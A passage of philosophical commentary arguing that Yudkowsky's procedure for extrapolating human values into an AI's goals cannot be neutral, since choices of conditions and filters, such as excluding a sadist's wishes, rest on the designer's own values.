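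Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices will make a huge difference. Different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. He considers this fine "As long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live", but that condition depends on someone's idea of nice.

Yudkowsky could defend a more modest kind of neutrality, in which designers influence the result without aiming at a particular one. Rolling dice to set the machine's random numbers, which he jokes about, could change the result without favoring anybody. The condition that people know more fits fairly well, because a designer can choose it without knowing what they will learn. The condition that they grow up together fits badly, because he hoped that company would make people nicer. If hoping for a kinder result is an acceptable reason to choose a condition, it is hard to explain why it is never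 an acceptable reason to choose a filter.

The remaining difference is one of degree. People with opposite values can accept "knew more" before they know the result, whereas someone whose wishes a filter would remove already knows that he will lose. Wide agreement on a filter doesn't make it neutral, since sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants could have agreed on one that left out the Anabaptists. Suppose a designer thinks that the Anabaptists' refusal should have blocked that filter, but that the sadist's refusal shouldn't block a filter against cruelty. The designer has to explain the difference, and can't do so without mentioning what the sadist wants.
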